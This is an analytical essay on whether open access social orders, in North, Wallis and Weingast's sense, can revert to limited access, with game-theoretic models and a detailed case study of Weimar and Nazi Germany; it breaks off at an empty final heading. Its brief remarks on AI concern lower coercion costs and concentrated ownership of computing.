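# Can open access orders revert to limited access? Historical reversals and the case of AI

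## Open and limited access orders, and what counts as a reversion

An open access order is a society in which anyone who meets the same general conditions can own property, found a firm or a political party, and use the courts. In a limited access order, a ruling coalition keeps the peace among its members by reserving such rights for them. The terms come from the economists Douglass North and John Joseph Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast. Their book *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) estimated that perhaps 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's people, had open access orders, and that no such society existed until about two centuries ago.

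Their main interest was how countries move from limited to open access. A reversion is the opposite change, in which an open access order becomes a limited one, suddenly or gradually. In an open access order, a government needs the support of a broad range of people and businesses to stay in power. Artificial intelligence might weaken that need in a new way if machines do the work of soldiers, police and officials, or if a handful of firms own the chips and data centres on which everyone else depends. It is hard to discuss whether this could happen without first deciding what would count as a reversion.

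### How a limited access order keeps the peace

North, Wallis and Weingast (2006) begin *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* with the problem of violence. They imagine two armed leaders who live near each other, each protecting a small group of clients. Neither can safely disarm, because whoever does so first risks being killed. They can still make peace by recognising each other's control over the land, labour and trade on their own sides. Both stay armed, but each now has something to lose by attacking, because land yields more in peace than in war.

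An armed leader who attacks gives up a rent. A rent is income above what a person or firm could earn under open competition; North and his co-authors define it a little more broadly, as the return on an asset above what it would earn in its best alternative use. Someone who would do a job for as little as $10 an hour and gets $15 earns a rent of $5 an hour. For the armed leader, the alternative use is war. Suppose his land brings in 100 a year in peace and 60 in war. His rent from peace is then 40 a year, and attacking makes sense only if he expects to win more than the total future rent he gives up.

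The arrangement depends on keeping other people out. Each new armed leader who gets a share leaves less for the others, and if the shares become too small, the leaders may prefer to fight again. They might also give one trader the sole right to trade across the border, which gives him a reason to keep them in power. The priest with the only recognised temple and the landowner with his own court have similar reasons to support them. Together with the armed leaders, these people make up the dominant coalition, the groups whose cooperation keeps a government in power and who share the gains of restricted access. On this account, their most valuable privilege is the right to form organisations whose contracts the state will enforce, since a group that can make binding agreements will outcompete people who can't.

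So restricting access both enriches the people at the top and keeps them from killing each other, and this second function separates the framework from a plain theory of plunder. *Limited access orders in the developing world* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) applies the same reasoning to today's low and middle-income countries, where elite factions divide up control of the economy and mostly stay peaceful because fighting would shrink their shares.

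Limited access orders vary widely. The 2009 book puts Tudor England, Putin's Russia and Mexico in the category, though it describes Mexico as a well-functioning state with the trappings of democracy. Holding elections therefore does not take a country out of the category. The book grades limited access orders by the organisations they can support. A fragile one can barely sustain the state itself, a basic one has a durable state but no strong organisations outside it, and a mature one has private organisations with some independence from the government.

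### What makes an order open

Four traits matter most here. First, a single political authority controls the army and the police. A merchant no longer needs an armed patron in case of civil war, but everyone now has to worry about whoever commands the one remaining force. Rules therefore have to limit its use, no matter who is general or president. North and colleagues cite Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Korean War, who sought more autonomy than his office allowed and was removed by President Truman.

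People can also form organisations freely. This is an impersonal right, which holds regardless of who someone is or whom they know. Its opposite is a selective privilege, which the grantor gives to named persons or firms and can take back. Britain made forming a company an impersonal right in 1844, when it introduced registration, which let a group get a corporation by filing the right forms at a government office. In the United States, about two hundred businesses incorporated from 1776 to 1800. By 1997 the country had 4.7 million corporations, an increase far larger than population growth can explain.

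Open access orders also have impartial law, meaning that courts apply the same rules to everybody and officials have to obey the rulings. By contrast, the Salic law of the early medieval Franks set fines according to the victim's standing, with at most 200 solidi for killing a free girl and 600 for killing a count.

The remaining trait is the double balance, the claim that open politics and an open economy keep each other open. New firms keep displacing old ones, so politicians cannot permanently decide who will be rich and grateful to them. Those firms, along with churches, unions and garden clubs, are already organised and can turn to politics when a government threatens them, and opposition parties gain votes by exposing attempts to restrict access. The term also applies to limited access orders, where it means that the division of rents has to match the division of violence capacity,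 the ability of an organisation to use or credibly threaten organised force. A faction that grows stronger without getting a larger share of rents may fight for one.

An observer can check the first three traits in one country in one year, but the double balance is a causal hypothesis, and the book's evidence for it is suggestive at best. Countries with incomes above $20,000 a head had about 64 formal trade and business associations per million people, against 2.8 in the poorest group. Excluding the oil states, the rich countries also had growing incomes in 84 percent of the years on record between 1950 and 2004, compared with 66 percent for countries below $20,000. Poorer countries grew faster in their good years, but they shrank more often and by more. Both comparisons group countries by income rather than social order, and neither establishes causation. The book describes its argument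 as a conceptual framework and its historical cases as illustrations, not conclusive tests.

A limited access order can open up once it meets three doorstep conditions. Elites can rely on the law in their dealings with one another. Organisations, including the state, outlive the people who run them, so a new king must repay what the old king borrowed. The armed forces answer to one political authority instead of to rival factions. Britain, France and the United States seem to have met these conditions in the late eighteenth century. Britain and the United States opened access between about 1800 and 1850, and France by 1880.

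In that last stage, elites turn their personal privileges into impersonal rights, first for each other and later for everyone else. The book also describes the reverse, in which a shift of power inside a coalition may give its members good reason to turn rights back into privileges. But that passage concerns limited access orders. The regressions the book lists, which include Venezuela and Russia in the 2000s and Germany in the 1930s, are all cases of a limited access order becoming a cruder one. The book classifies Nazi Germany as a fall from a mature to a basic limited access order, which would mean Germany had never been open, though whether the Weimar Republic had already become an open access order is disputed. None of these is a reversion in the sense used here, and whether any country that completed the transition has ever gone back is a separate question. In principle one could. North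 and colleagues wrote in 2006 that moving between orders in either direction is difficult and rare, which does not rule it out.

### Four things that are not reversion

Lobbying for rents is the easiest thing to confuse with reversion. Businesses in open access orders seek rents constantly, and the framework allows for that. Suppose sugar growers persuade a legislature to impose a tariff. Shoppers pay more, but the tariff protects every grower, including new ones, and soft-drink makers can organise to get it repealed. Lobbying for an extra advantage like this is different from lobbying to survive. According to North and colleagues, a firm in an open access order does not have to take part in politics to keep its property or have its contracts enforced, so it is more serious if ordinary firms start having to.

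Corruption is more closely related to reversion, and the 2006 paper calls the limited access order a generalisation of ideas about corruption. But an official who takes a bribe in an open access order is breaking a rule that other people continue to follow, and he has to hide it. In a limited access order, favouring one's own people is how the system normally works. The book cites a study of corruption in India to argue that limited access orders cannot even issue driving licences impersonally, though one country is weak evidence for such a general claim. A reversion also need not involve bribery. For example, a parliament can legally pass a statute that exempts one named company from a tax its competitors pay.

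Democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens elections, courts and civil liberties, overlaps with reversion much more, and may well be how most reversions would begin. But backsliding is a political change, and a reversion also closes the economy. A government could rig its electoral districts and bully journalists while people without political connections could still register companies and win contract cases. If the double balance holds, that combination shouldn't last, and either politics will reopen or the economy will close too. Defining backsliding as reversion would make that prediction impossible to test.

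Governments of open access orders sometimes seize a firm or a piece of land, occasionally without a good reason. Whether a single seizure counts toward a reversion depends on what happens afterward. If the owner sues and gets compensation, and other owners keep investing as before, the general rule still holds. If the other owners conclude that they need political connections to protect their property, the seizure has changed the terms on which all of them hold it.

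### A test

These distinctions reduce to four questions about any right that matters, such as owning a business, publishing a newspaper or standing for office:

1. Does the right come from a general rule or from an individual deal?
2. Can whoever granted it withdraw it at will?
3. Does a court enforce it against the government?
4. Can outsiders still found rival firms and parties?

In an open access order, a woman who wants to run a trucking company can get a licence by meeting conditions set out in a statute, such as insurance, inspected lorries and a fee. The clerk who issues it doesn't need to know her. The ministry can revoke the licence only by showing that she broke a condition. If it revokes the licence because she gave money to the opposition, she can challenge the decision in court and win. Competitors can get licences under the same statute, and a new political party can register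 even if it wants to abolish trucking licences.

In a limited access order the statute may be identical, but the applicant waits until someone close to the minister vouches for him. He then keeps the licence only as long as he is useful, perhaps by hauling goods cheaply for the minister's allies. If he falls out of favour he loses it, and no judge will give it back. North and colleagues point out that people who hold such privileges often reward supporters by charging less than the market would bear, as with public water in many poorer countries, where people get access in return for votes. An outsider may never get a licence at all. The same paper cites the economist Hernando de Soto's work on how hard it was to start a T-shirt factory in Peru as a classic case of a state discouraging business by people outside the elite.

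Open and limited access orders can have the same statutes, so the statutes alone can't show which kind of order a country has. North and his co-authors make the same point about elections, which produce different results depending on whether rivals can organise. The evidence has to come from practice: who was refused, whose licence the ministry cancelled, how judges ruled and whether officials complied.

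The four answers are not equally important. Every open access order makes many individual deals, such as contracts for fighter jets, so a bespoke contract means little on its own. It becomes a means of control when the official can also cancel it at will and the firm cannot challenge the decision in court. Whether outsiders can still organise probably matters most over the long run, because new firms and parties have the strongest reasons to fight for the other three. There is no agreed threshold for how many rights must be lost before an order has reverted. A sensible standard is that the answers have changed in both politics and business, for ordinary applicants as well as the government's enemies, and that they stay changed after the leader who began the change has gone.

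Both orders are ideal types, and real countries show degrees of each. The book dates the United States' transition to about 1850, yet Congress passed the Civil Rights Act only in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and the book treats the inclusion of Black Americans as still incomplete. The country was therefore fairly open to some of its people while closed to others. The 2006 paper treats the rule of law as a matter of degree and finds no clean break between the orders in the historical record. It also describes a "missing middle", with few countries settled between developed and undeveloped societies. These two positions are in some tension, which matters for reversion. If the gap is real, a country that has lost part of its openness should either recover it or go on to lose the rest. A country that stayed halfway for several decades would be evidence against the framework.

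## Theory: why open access holds and when closing it would pay

Every government has reasons to close access. It can reward its friends by shutting out their competitors, and it can tilt the rules against the opposition. Governments in limited access orders survive this way, so North, Wallis and Weingast need to explain why governments in open access orders mostly behave differently. Their 2007 paper with Steven Webb describes the two orders as separate equilibria, each sustaining itself in its own way. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. If this is right, a country that loses a little of its openness should tend to recover it.

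### The forces against closure

In the 2009 book, North and colleagues list several forces that make closure hard, and they stress that no single one would be enough. The simplest is the entry of new competitors. Suppose a government lets a friendly cement company double its prices to enrich it. Anyone can start a cement company in an open access order, so the high price attracts competitors until the extra profit disappears. The government can protect that profit only by keeping new companies out as well, which gives both the excluded companies and the builders who buy cement a reason to oppose the policy.

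Whether groups fight depends on how much they are losing. The political scientist Robert Dahl observed that different groups dominate different issues, so property developers lobby hard about urban development and ignore farm policy. North and his co-authors add that the set of active groups can change. A group that takes too much draws others into the argument, so sensible lobbyists limit what they ask for. Competitive prices help draw others in, because expensive cement soon makes houses expensive, and people who never think about cement start asking why. North and his co-authors accept that some markets escape this pressure, such as agriculture and, in the mid-twentieth century, American airlines.

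Political parties have their own reasons to tolerate rivals. After the Federalist Party disappeared in the United States, between 1816 and 1824, the victorious Jeffersonians split into factions that worked badly together. Martin Van Buren, who later became president, concluded that politicians compromise with their allies only when they can't win otherwise. On this reasoning, a party that destroyed the opposition would also damage itself. But a limited access order holds its factions together by paying them rents, and a ruling party that could do the same would lose this reason to tolerate an opposition.

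Closure also costs the government money. Government spending averaged 53 percent of GDP in countries with incomes above $20,000 per person, compared with 27 percent in countries between $2,000 and $5,000. Open access orders fund their spending with broad taxes on income and consumption, which bring in less when the economy shrinks. A government that closes many markets will therefore have to cut spending that its own supporters rely on, while capital and skilled people move abroad. The damage comes quickly in small trading countries because their tax revenue depends on exports. A country with a large home market presumably has more time before the damage shows.

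Finally, citizens of open access orders believe that everybody is entitled to the same basic rights, and they withdraw support from officials who violate those rights. North and colleagues think such beliefs last only if they are roughly true, which is one reason they give for the heavy spending on schools, roads and unemployment insurance. This spending spreads the gains from markets and makes voters less likely to demand policies that would wreck markets. Because the benefits go to anyone who qualifies, officials also find it hard to threaten to take away an opponent's pension.

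All of these forces take time to work, and most of them depend on elections and free organisation continuing. The theory allows for an exception, a "constitutional coup" that changes the rules of the game dramatically and quickly. The exception is a large one, because people who want to close an order have every reason to start by changing the rules. The forces explain why ordinary favouritism stays limited better than they explain why open access would survive a government that weakens its opponents before handing out rents.

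*Access orders and the 'new' new institutional economics of development* also questions the framework's picture of competition. It argues that the idea of an open access order keeps key features of neoclassical economics, the standard theory of competitive markets. If entering markets in rich countries is harder than that theory assumes, rents will last longer and open access will depend more on the other forces.

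### The record of reversals

In a 2013 book on developing countries, North, Wallis, Webb and Weingast claimed to have seen no case of an open access order reverting. Webb later conceded that surviving some challenges does not mean surviving all of them, and wrote that reversions seem possible and that whether they will happen is an empirical question. His example was France, which he considered open from the late nineteenth century until the German conquest pushed it back to limited access under the Vichy government. Conquest is weak evidence about whether the internal forces that sustain open access work, though. The Weimar Republic is a harder case for the framework. Open access collapsed there in 1930–31, according to *Weimar Germany* (2015), by the economic historian Alfred Reckendrees. He proposes that open political and economic competition is not enough, and that governments also need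 the capacity to create legitimacy.

Even if no country had reverted, the record would be short, since the first countries opened about two centuries ago and many opened much later. If the 25 open access orders counted in 2009 were independent cases, a record without reversals would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of reversion of up to about 11 percent per country over the same period. The cases also weren't independent, because during the Cold War American aid to Western Europe often required market reforms and the Soviet threat gave those countries a reason to cooperate.

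Hindsight also makes the claim hard to test, because writers can always describe a country that closes as one that had never fully opened, as the 2009 book does with Germany. Testing it properly would require classifying countries using only what observers could have known at the time, and then seeing which closed.

Hall (2025), in *History in the Shadow of Violence*, reproduces figures by the political scientist Gary Cox, North and Weingast on how long 697 regimes in 162 countries have lasted since 1840. The median regime lasted 8 years overall, 12.5 years in countries between the 75th and 90th percentiles of income, and 60 years in the richest tenth. We would expect this jump near the top if stability came from a change of social order instead of rising steadily with income. However, a lasting regime isn't necessarily an open one, and stability may cause wealth as well as result from it.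 Even in the richest tenth of countries, one regime in ten ended within about a decade.

Some historians also doubt that open politics and open markets depend on each other as closely as the double balance requires. Wegner, in *Reassessing the dependence of capitalism on democracy*, argues that the lack of democracy in Imperial Germany helped produce a liberal economic order. If he is right, a government could close politics, leave much of the economy open for a long time, and perhaps never suffer the economic damage that the theory predicts.

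### Weingast's coordination game

A belief in equal rights does not stop a ruler unless people act on it, and resisting a government is dangerous if no one else joins in. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analyses this as a coordination problem among citizens, and the 2009 book relies on his argument.

The game has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power. He moves first and either respects the citizens' rights or violates them. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. If both resist, the ruler loses power. If only one does, he keeps it, and that group is worse off for having resisted.

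These payoffs are illustrative, not Weingast's own. Suppose two groups each have 8 when the ruler respects their rights, and he then takes 3 from each. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1. If both groups stay passive, each ends up with 5. If both resist, they recover what he took and have 7 each. A group that resists alone ends up with 4. Each group therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and there are two equilibria. In one, both groups would resist, so the ruler expects resistance and leaves them alone. In the other, neither would resist, so he takes from both. The two equilibria have the same laws and payoffs and differ only in what people expect.

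A clever ruler would take from one group and share some of the proceeds with the other. For example, he might take 4 from group B, give 1 to group A and keep 3.

| What happens in one year | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler respects both groups' rights | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler takes from B, nobody resists | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Ruler takes from B, only B resists | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Ruler takes from B, both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

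Group A has 9 if it stays passive and 7 if it helps B, so it stays passive. B knows this and gives in, because it would have 3 if it resisted alone and 4 if it did not resist. The ruler gets 5 instead of 2. If the players meet only once, he can always exploit B without meeting resistance.

If they meet every year, A has something to lose by abandoning B. Suppose that after A abandons B, neither group ever defends the other again, and the ruler picks his victim at random each year. A then gets 9 in half of the years and 4 in the other half, an average of 6.5 instead of the 8 it could have had every year. A gains 2 this year by abandoning B but loses 1.5 in each later year, so it should defend B if it cares about the next two years nearly as much as this one.

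That reasoning fails if A is confident that the ruler will always choose B. A would then get 9 every year and have no selfish reason to help. Equal rights are safest when every group thinks it could be next, and less safe where one group is a permanent minority. Repeating the game doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, in which neither group helps because neither expects help from the other.

Weingast thinks citizens have difficulty resolving asymmetries like this one without some central coordination. A constitution or a pact between rival elites can help by setting limits on a ruler in advance, which gives people a reason to expect others to react if the ruler violates those limits. He applies the idea to the Glorious Revolution in seventeenth-century England, among other cases.

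The people who carry out a ruler's orders face a similar problem. A police officer who refuses to make an unlawful arrest may lose her job if she is the only one, while a refusal by the whole station is much harder to punish. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that human rights laws can coordinate officials' expectations about each other if everybody knows the laws and knows that everybody else knows them. Publicising such laws could then make governments more likely to comply, even where citizens are slow to protest. This protection requires officials who can refuse, so it would weaken if AI took over much of their work.

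### A worked example of closing access

Weingast's game shows when a ruler could get away with a violation, but the size of his gain is an assumption. In practice, it depends on how much closure damages the economy. Hall gives a similar calculation for limited access orders, where a faction keeps the peace as long as its rents exceed its expected gain from fighting, which is its chance of winning times the total rents, minus the cost of fighting.

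Suppose an open access economy produces 100 a year and the coalition in power gets 20 (these figures are invented). If the coalition closes access, output falls to 60. It can now take 45 percent of that, or 27, but it has to spend 10 on police, censors and informers to keep everyone else out. That leaves it with 17, so it earns more by keeping access open.

North and colleagues give two reasons in their 2006 paper why output falls when access closes. A closed government can survive without the support of outsiders, so outsiders can't trust its promises to protect their property, and they invest less in machines and education. Prices also stop reflecting scarcity when sellers give discounts to political friends.

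Four quantities decide the result: the output lost by exclusion, the share the coalition can take, the cost of coercion and the chance that the attempt fails. If Y is output after closure, s the coalition's share, C the cost of coercion, f the chance of failure and R what the coalition gets under open access, and if failure leaves it with nothing, closing pays when

(1 − f) × (s × Y − C) > R

With no risk of failure, any one of three modest changes would let the coalition in the example break even. Output could fall only to about 67, the coalition's share could rise to 50 percent, or coercion could cost 7 instead of 10. AI might lower coercion costs by doing the work of police and officials, and it might limit the lost output if a few firms with their own data centres could produce much of what excluded people used to produce.

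The risk of failure can outweigh a fairly large gain. If coercion cost only 4, the coalition would expect 23 from a successful closure, but a 13 percent chance of getting nothing would cancel the advantage over 20. If the leaders expected to go to prison after a failed attempt, an even smaller risk would deter them.

The coalition may also expect less than 20 from leaving access open, because it could lose the next election. Suppose it has an even chance of losing and would get only 10 out of office. It then expects 15 from staying open, which is less than the 17 from closing. If it would still get 16 after losing, it would expect 18 and leave access open. This is why North and his co-authors think constitutions should limit what is at stake in an election, since politicians who would lose less by leaving office have less reason to stop holding elections.

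The losses from closing access also take time to appear, because factories and skilled workers remain at first. Suppose output is still 90 in the first year and drops to 60 after that. The coalition gets 30.5 in the first year and 17 in each later year. After four years it has collected 81.5, compared with 80 under open access, but after five years it has fallen behind. A coalition that doesn't expect to last five years might therefore close access even though doing so would make it poorer in the long run.

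The example also treats the coalition as a single person, which North and colleagues criticise in other theories of the state. Each member cares about his own share. If ten equal members split 20, they get 2 each. If eight of them close access, expel the other two and split 17, they get slightly more than 2 each. The 2006 paper describes what limits this in limited access orders, which is that a smaller coalition is also weaker and more likely to fall. Anything that lets a small group hold power safely makes it more tempting to drop partners.

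### What the models leave unknown

Nobody has measured any of the four quantities for a mature democracy. Closure fails by a small margin with the chosen numbers but would succeed with equally plausible ones. The income gap between rich open countries and poor closed ones isn't an estimate of the output lost by closing, because the two groups differ in many other ways and a rich country that closes keeps its roads, factories and educated people for a while. National accounts don't show the share that a ruling group takes, since much of it comes as cheap loans, contracts for relatives and protection from competitors.

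The models also assume that rulers want income. Some may close access even at a loss because they fear prosecution, hate a minority or believe their opponents will destroy the country. A coalition can also act on a mistaken estimate, and the people best placed to correct it may be afraid to.

Another limitation of Weingast's game is that it is consistent with almost any outcome, because both resistance and passivity are equilibria. Whether or not citizens defend a court against the government, their behavior fits one of the two. To predict which one will occur, a researcher would need evidence from before the crisis about what people expect from each other. Researchers can survey people, but respondents may not know how they will behave, and their answers can change quickly once they see a few others give in.

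The cost of coercion is probably the hardest of the four to estimate in advance. Police budgets are public in most democracies, but the cost also depends on how many soldiers, clerks and judges would refuse to cooperate, and a government trying to close access can't know that until it gives the order.

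## Germany from 1924 to 1945

The Weimar Republic (1919–1933) is the only case that scholars using the framework have proposed as an open access order that failed from within. North, Wallis and Weingast place Germany's transition to open access in the 1950s, but Reckendrees argues in *Weimar Germany* that the republic was open from 1924 to 1930 and that its own elites and voters then closed it.

### What the republic opened

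Much of the economy had already opened under the Kaiser. From 1870 Germans could create a joint-stock company by registering it, without permission from a king or parliament, and from 1892 smaller businesses could register as limited liability companies. Courts were independent, and officials needed a legal basis for anything they did. Access to political power, however, remained limited. The Kaiser chose and dismissed the chancellor, and in Prussia, the largest state, the richest taxpayers, who together paid a third of direct taxes, elected a third of the state parliament. The constitution of 1919 opened politics by letting men and women aged 20 and over elect the president and the national parliament, the Reichstag. It also let citizens form any party that stayed within the criminal law.

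The government took longer to gain control over organised force. In 1919 it had no reliable army or police, so it used the Freikorps, paramilitary groups whose officers opposed the new democracy, to put down a revolt on the far left. In March 1920 the radical right tried to seize power in the Kapp putsch, and the army command stayed neutral. The trade unions called a general strike, many industrialists declared their support for the republic, and the putsch collapsed within days. The army went on making secret arms agreements with the Soviet Union without fully informing the government, which dismissed the army's commander, General von Seeckt, in 1926. Secret rearmament continued, but the government now took part in it. Reckendrees dates control over violent organisations from 1923, but he also writes that the government gained full control of the army only when it dismissed Seeckt. If the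 later date is used, the open period may have lasted four years instead of six.

He also looked for the rents that hold a dominant coalition together and found few. The government subsidised heavy industry and shipbuilding in the mid-1920s, but parliament controlled the money and the public could debate it. The main exception was secret support for German-owned firms in the part of Upper Silesia that now belonged to Poland. The government wanted Germans to stay there so that it could claim the territory back later, and the secrecy left the government open to blackmail.

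Most voters accepted the republic. Between 1920 and 1930 its three founding parties, the Social Democrats, the Catholic Centre and the liberal Democrats, won between 43 and 50 percent of the vote. The German People's Party, in which business leaders were strongly represented, came to accept democracy as the only workable form of government and sat in almost every coalition until 1931. The nationalist and fascist right won about 25 percent in the 1924 elections, and its share then fell until the Great Depression.

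Business accepted the republic partly because of a bargain it had struck in November 1918, when a socialist revolution looked possible. Leading employers accepted collective wage agreements, an eight-hour day and a say for workers in running the shop floor, and in return the unions accepted private ownership. If the two sides could not agree on wages, a state official settled the dispute, which encouraged both to make extreme demands and blame the government for the result.

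### The collapse, 1928 to 1933

The bargain began to break down before the worst of the Depression. In the autumn of 1928, employers in heavy industry locked out 240,000 workers. The managing director of their association said the aim was to oppose an economic order that must end in socialism, "if not bolshevism". Reckendrees describes him as an outlier at the time. But over the next few years more industrialists took his side, and in many business associations conservatives who wanted to end collective bargaining pushed out those who had defended the compromise.

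Parliamentary government broke down over the budget. Since 1927 employers and workers had paid equal contributions to unemployment insurance, and in the Depression tax revenue shrank just as more people needed benefits. The coalition under the Social Democrat Hermann Müller could not agree on how to fund the scheme and resigned in 1930. From that summer his successor, Heinrich Brüning, and the chancellors after him governed without a parliamentary majority, through emergency decrees that President Hindenburg signed, as the constitution allowed. Brüning cut wages and benefits, partly because the gold standard ruled out devaluation and partly because he hoped to get out of paying reparations for the First World War.

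The Nazis and the other main nationalist party together won only 41.4 percent of the vote in November 1932. President Hindenburg could nevertheless appoint a government without a majority, and in January 1933, under pressure from right-wing politicians and businessmen, he made Hitler chancellor. The Reichstag approved the new government in March.

The double balance predicts that organised businesses will resist a government that closes politics. In Germany they mostly didn't, and Reckendrees argues that this was because nobody was threatening their own economic freedom. They could still own property, register companies and sue each other. As long as the economy stays open, he argues, business organisations have no reason of their own to keep politics open. Democracy had also become expensive for them. The Depression had cut their profits, and rule without parliament promised weaker unions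 and less welfare spending.

Most of these business leaders wanted something like the old empire and did not foresee a Nazi dictatorship. Reckendrees quotes the historian Gerald Feldman as saying that "they got more than they bargained for". They wrongly assumed that they would belong to the coalition that made the rules.

Germany arguably passed through both equilibria of Weingast's coordination game in thirteen years. In 1920 unions and many employers resisted an obvious breach of the constitution at the same time. By 1933 many employers wanted to get rid of the unions, and every step since 1930 had some legal basis, so there was no clear moment when each group could expect the others to act.

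### Whether it was ever securely open

Steven Webb, North's co-author, interprets these years differently. He thinks military defeat and revolution moved Germany further from open access than it had been in 1913, despite its new constitution. The government lost its monopoly on violence, and big businessmen helped pay for the Freikorps. Even in the calmer late 1920s, extreme parties on the left and right kept armed wings that the police could not control. Webb also doubts that the government commanded the army after 1926. It may have just tolerated secret rearmament in exchange for protection against extremists.

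The economy had narrowed too, in his view. Anyone could still register a company, but the hyperinflation of 1923 had destroyed the savings of much of the middle class, so few people had the capital to start one. Smaller firms lost their working capital, while large firms with access to central bank credit or American loans did well. Six chemical companies merged into IG Farben, which then controlled almost the whole German chemical industry. In 1926 seven iron and steel companies formed Vereinigte Stahlwerke, which produced 40 percent of the country's steel and 20 percent of its coal.

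The steelmakers also weakened the opposition to their cartel. Before the war, machine builders had to buy steel at cartel prices, which gave them a reason to fight the cartel. In the 1920s the steelmakers agreed to pay machine builders rebates on the steel in the machines they exported, a private settlement with the customers best placed to object to high prices.

Webb's economic evidence is weaker than his evidence about violence. A person who has lost her savings still has the right to found a firm, and open access doesn't require that everyone can afford to. Reckendrees points out that Britain and France also allowed cartels. He notes that German homicides rose only slightly, to 1.2 per 100,000 people, and puts the American rate about ten times higher. But German political parties commanded private armies, which a murder rate doesn't measure.

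Webb allows that the republic may have succeeded briefly between 1926 and 1930, but he thinks politics and the economy never had time to start reinforcing each other. If Reckendrees is right, the claim that no open access order has ever reverted is false, and the double balance failed under its first serious strain. If Weimar never qualified, the claim survives but is much less useful for prediction, because it applies only to countries where political and economic openness already sustain each other, and it is hard to know which countries those are until a crisis comes.

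Reckendrees objects to making a working double balance part of the definition of open access, because then no open access order could ever fail. Judged on the other three traits, Weimar Germany has a reasonable claim to have been an open access order from 1926 to 1930. Reckendrees adds that a stricter standard would also exclude other countries, such as the United States, which did not fully control violent organisations in the South until the 1960s.

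### How rights became privileges

Access closed first in politics, under Brüning, and the rest followed much faster after January 1933. Hitler took emergency powers soon after the Reichstag fire on 27 February. The last election with opposition parties, in early March, took place amid Nazi terror, according to *When Democracy Breaks* (Fung, Moss and Westad, 2024). The government broke up the trade unions in May and made the Nazi Party the only legal party in July.

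Employers had wanted the unions gone, but the regime also took away employers' ability to organise, by suppressing independent organisations or forcing them to accept Nazi control. A firm with a complaint could no longer join others in an association that the government had to listen to, or support a party that might win the next election. Nobody could make the Nazi Party keep a promise, because it had no rivals and depended on one man.

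Jewish owners lost their property rights. For several years officials, party members and business rivals pressed them to sell. In 1938 the government made them register their assets, barred them from running shops and workshops, and let officials order them to sell. The regime called the transfer of their businesses to non-Jewish owners "Aryanisation", and other companies profited from it.

The large banks increased their lending for these purchases in 1937 and 1938, partly because they feared the state, according to *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* (Hayes, 2008). The bankers worried that the government would set up its own company to take over Jewish businesses. If that company succeeded, it would strengthen the case for state ownership, and if it failed, it might ruin firms that had often been the banks' customers. The banks therefore helped to destroy other people's property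 rights partly to protect their own position.

After 1933 property was no longer an impersonal right, because its security depended first on whether the regime classified the owner as Jewish. Other owners generally kept their factories and profits, and some added to them by acquiring Jewish property or using the forced labour of concentration camp prisoners. Historians have long argued over whether these owners still had rights or only privileges that the regime found it convenient to respect.

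### How much freedom industry kept

Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s*, distinguishes ownership from control to ask about economies that fall between Soviet planning and capitalism. The Nazi government generally did not want to own industry. The state had acquired a large industrial group and several big banks during the crisis of the early 1930s, and the regime sold them back to private owners in the mid-1930s. *Against the Mainstream*, a study of these sales, found that no Western capitalist country was systematically selling state-owned firms at the time. It attributes the policy to the cost of rearmament and the wish to win support for the government and the Nazi Party.

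Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue against the common view that private property in Nazi industry was a formality. They accept that the state rationed materials and issued licences, but maintain that firms still had ample room to decide what to produce and where to invest. Even for war projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract. It let firms choose among several types of contract, partly because its leaders believed that private owners had stronger incentives to be efficient.

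Hayes, a historian of German corporations, calls the main propositions in this account half-truths. He agrees that the regime preferred rewards to force. But he thinks that a few spectacular cases of force changed how everyone else behaved:

- In 1933 the government forced the sale of the Junkers aircraft company.
- In 1934 the economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, compelled private companies to pay for a new firm, Brabag, that would make petrol from brown coal.
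- In 1937 Hermann Göring took the Salzgitter iron ore fields from the steel companies to supply a new state steelworks named after himself. When they resisted, he indicated that he would use the laws against economic sabotage on their leaders.

The government kept threatening industry between these cases. In October 1938 Göring demanded that industry earn an extra billion Reichsmarks from exports in the coming year, and threatened to appoint a commissioner with the power to seize whole sectors if it failed. An unsigned note of a meeting of industrialists that month warned that if they gave the state reason to complain, "an expropriation will not be avoidable". Hayes thinks its author was Ernst Poensgen, chairman of Vereinigte Stahlwerke, which had produced 40 percent of Germany's steel.

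According to Hayes, Buchheim thinks that executives never took such threats seriously because nationalising industry would have harmed the regime more than it helped, and Scherner adds that the regime rarely carried them out after 1936–37. Hayes replies that earlier examples had made it less necessary to do so. He argues that executives' usual worry was losing business to a more obedient competitor. When IG Farben was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibres, five new firms with semi-public finance were founded to make up the difference. General Motors, which owned the carmaker Opel, withdrew its American managers from Opel's board in 1939 and agreed to make parts for German bombers. Hayes, citing the historian Henry Turner, says it did so only to stop Junkers from taking over Opel with government approval.

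Hayes's best evidence concerns projects that firms wanted and the state blocked. Early in 1939, before the war, the chemical company Degussa applied for permits and building materials for a new sodium plant and a new hydrogen peroxide plant. The official in charge of the chemical industry, who had once worked for IG Farben, refused both until 1942. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben. In hydrogen peroxide it lost ground to state-founded plants and to the better-connected firms of Albert Pietzsch, who was also president of the national economic chamber.

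Degussa had the money for these plants. Large firms built up big reserves in the 1930s, but these don't show that the firms were independent, because the government capped dividends and controlled the materials and labour that a firm needed to spend what it kept. It also raised the tax on company profits from 20 percent in 1935 to 55 percent in 1942.

The two sides are partly describing different things. Buchheim and Scherner mainly examine how the state got firms to do what it wanted, while Hayes gives more weight to what happened when a firm wanted something else. His examples come from very large companies, and he allows that Buchheim and Scherner's account may have some value for smaller ones. The German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45* (2009) carried a response from Buchheim and Scherner and a rejoinder from Hayes.

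Much of Buchheim and Scherner's case could be true without making Nazi Germany an open access order. The question of reversion depends on whether an owner could safely refuse the state and hold it to its promises. If firms regularly sued the regime over broken contracts and won, that would be strong evidence against the view that their rights had become privileges. Evidence that the regime usually kept its contracts is weaker, because the regime had its own reasons to keep them while it needed the weapons.

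### What one case can show

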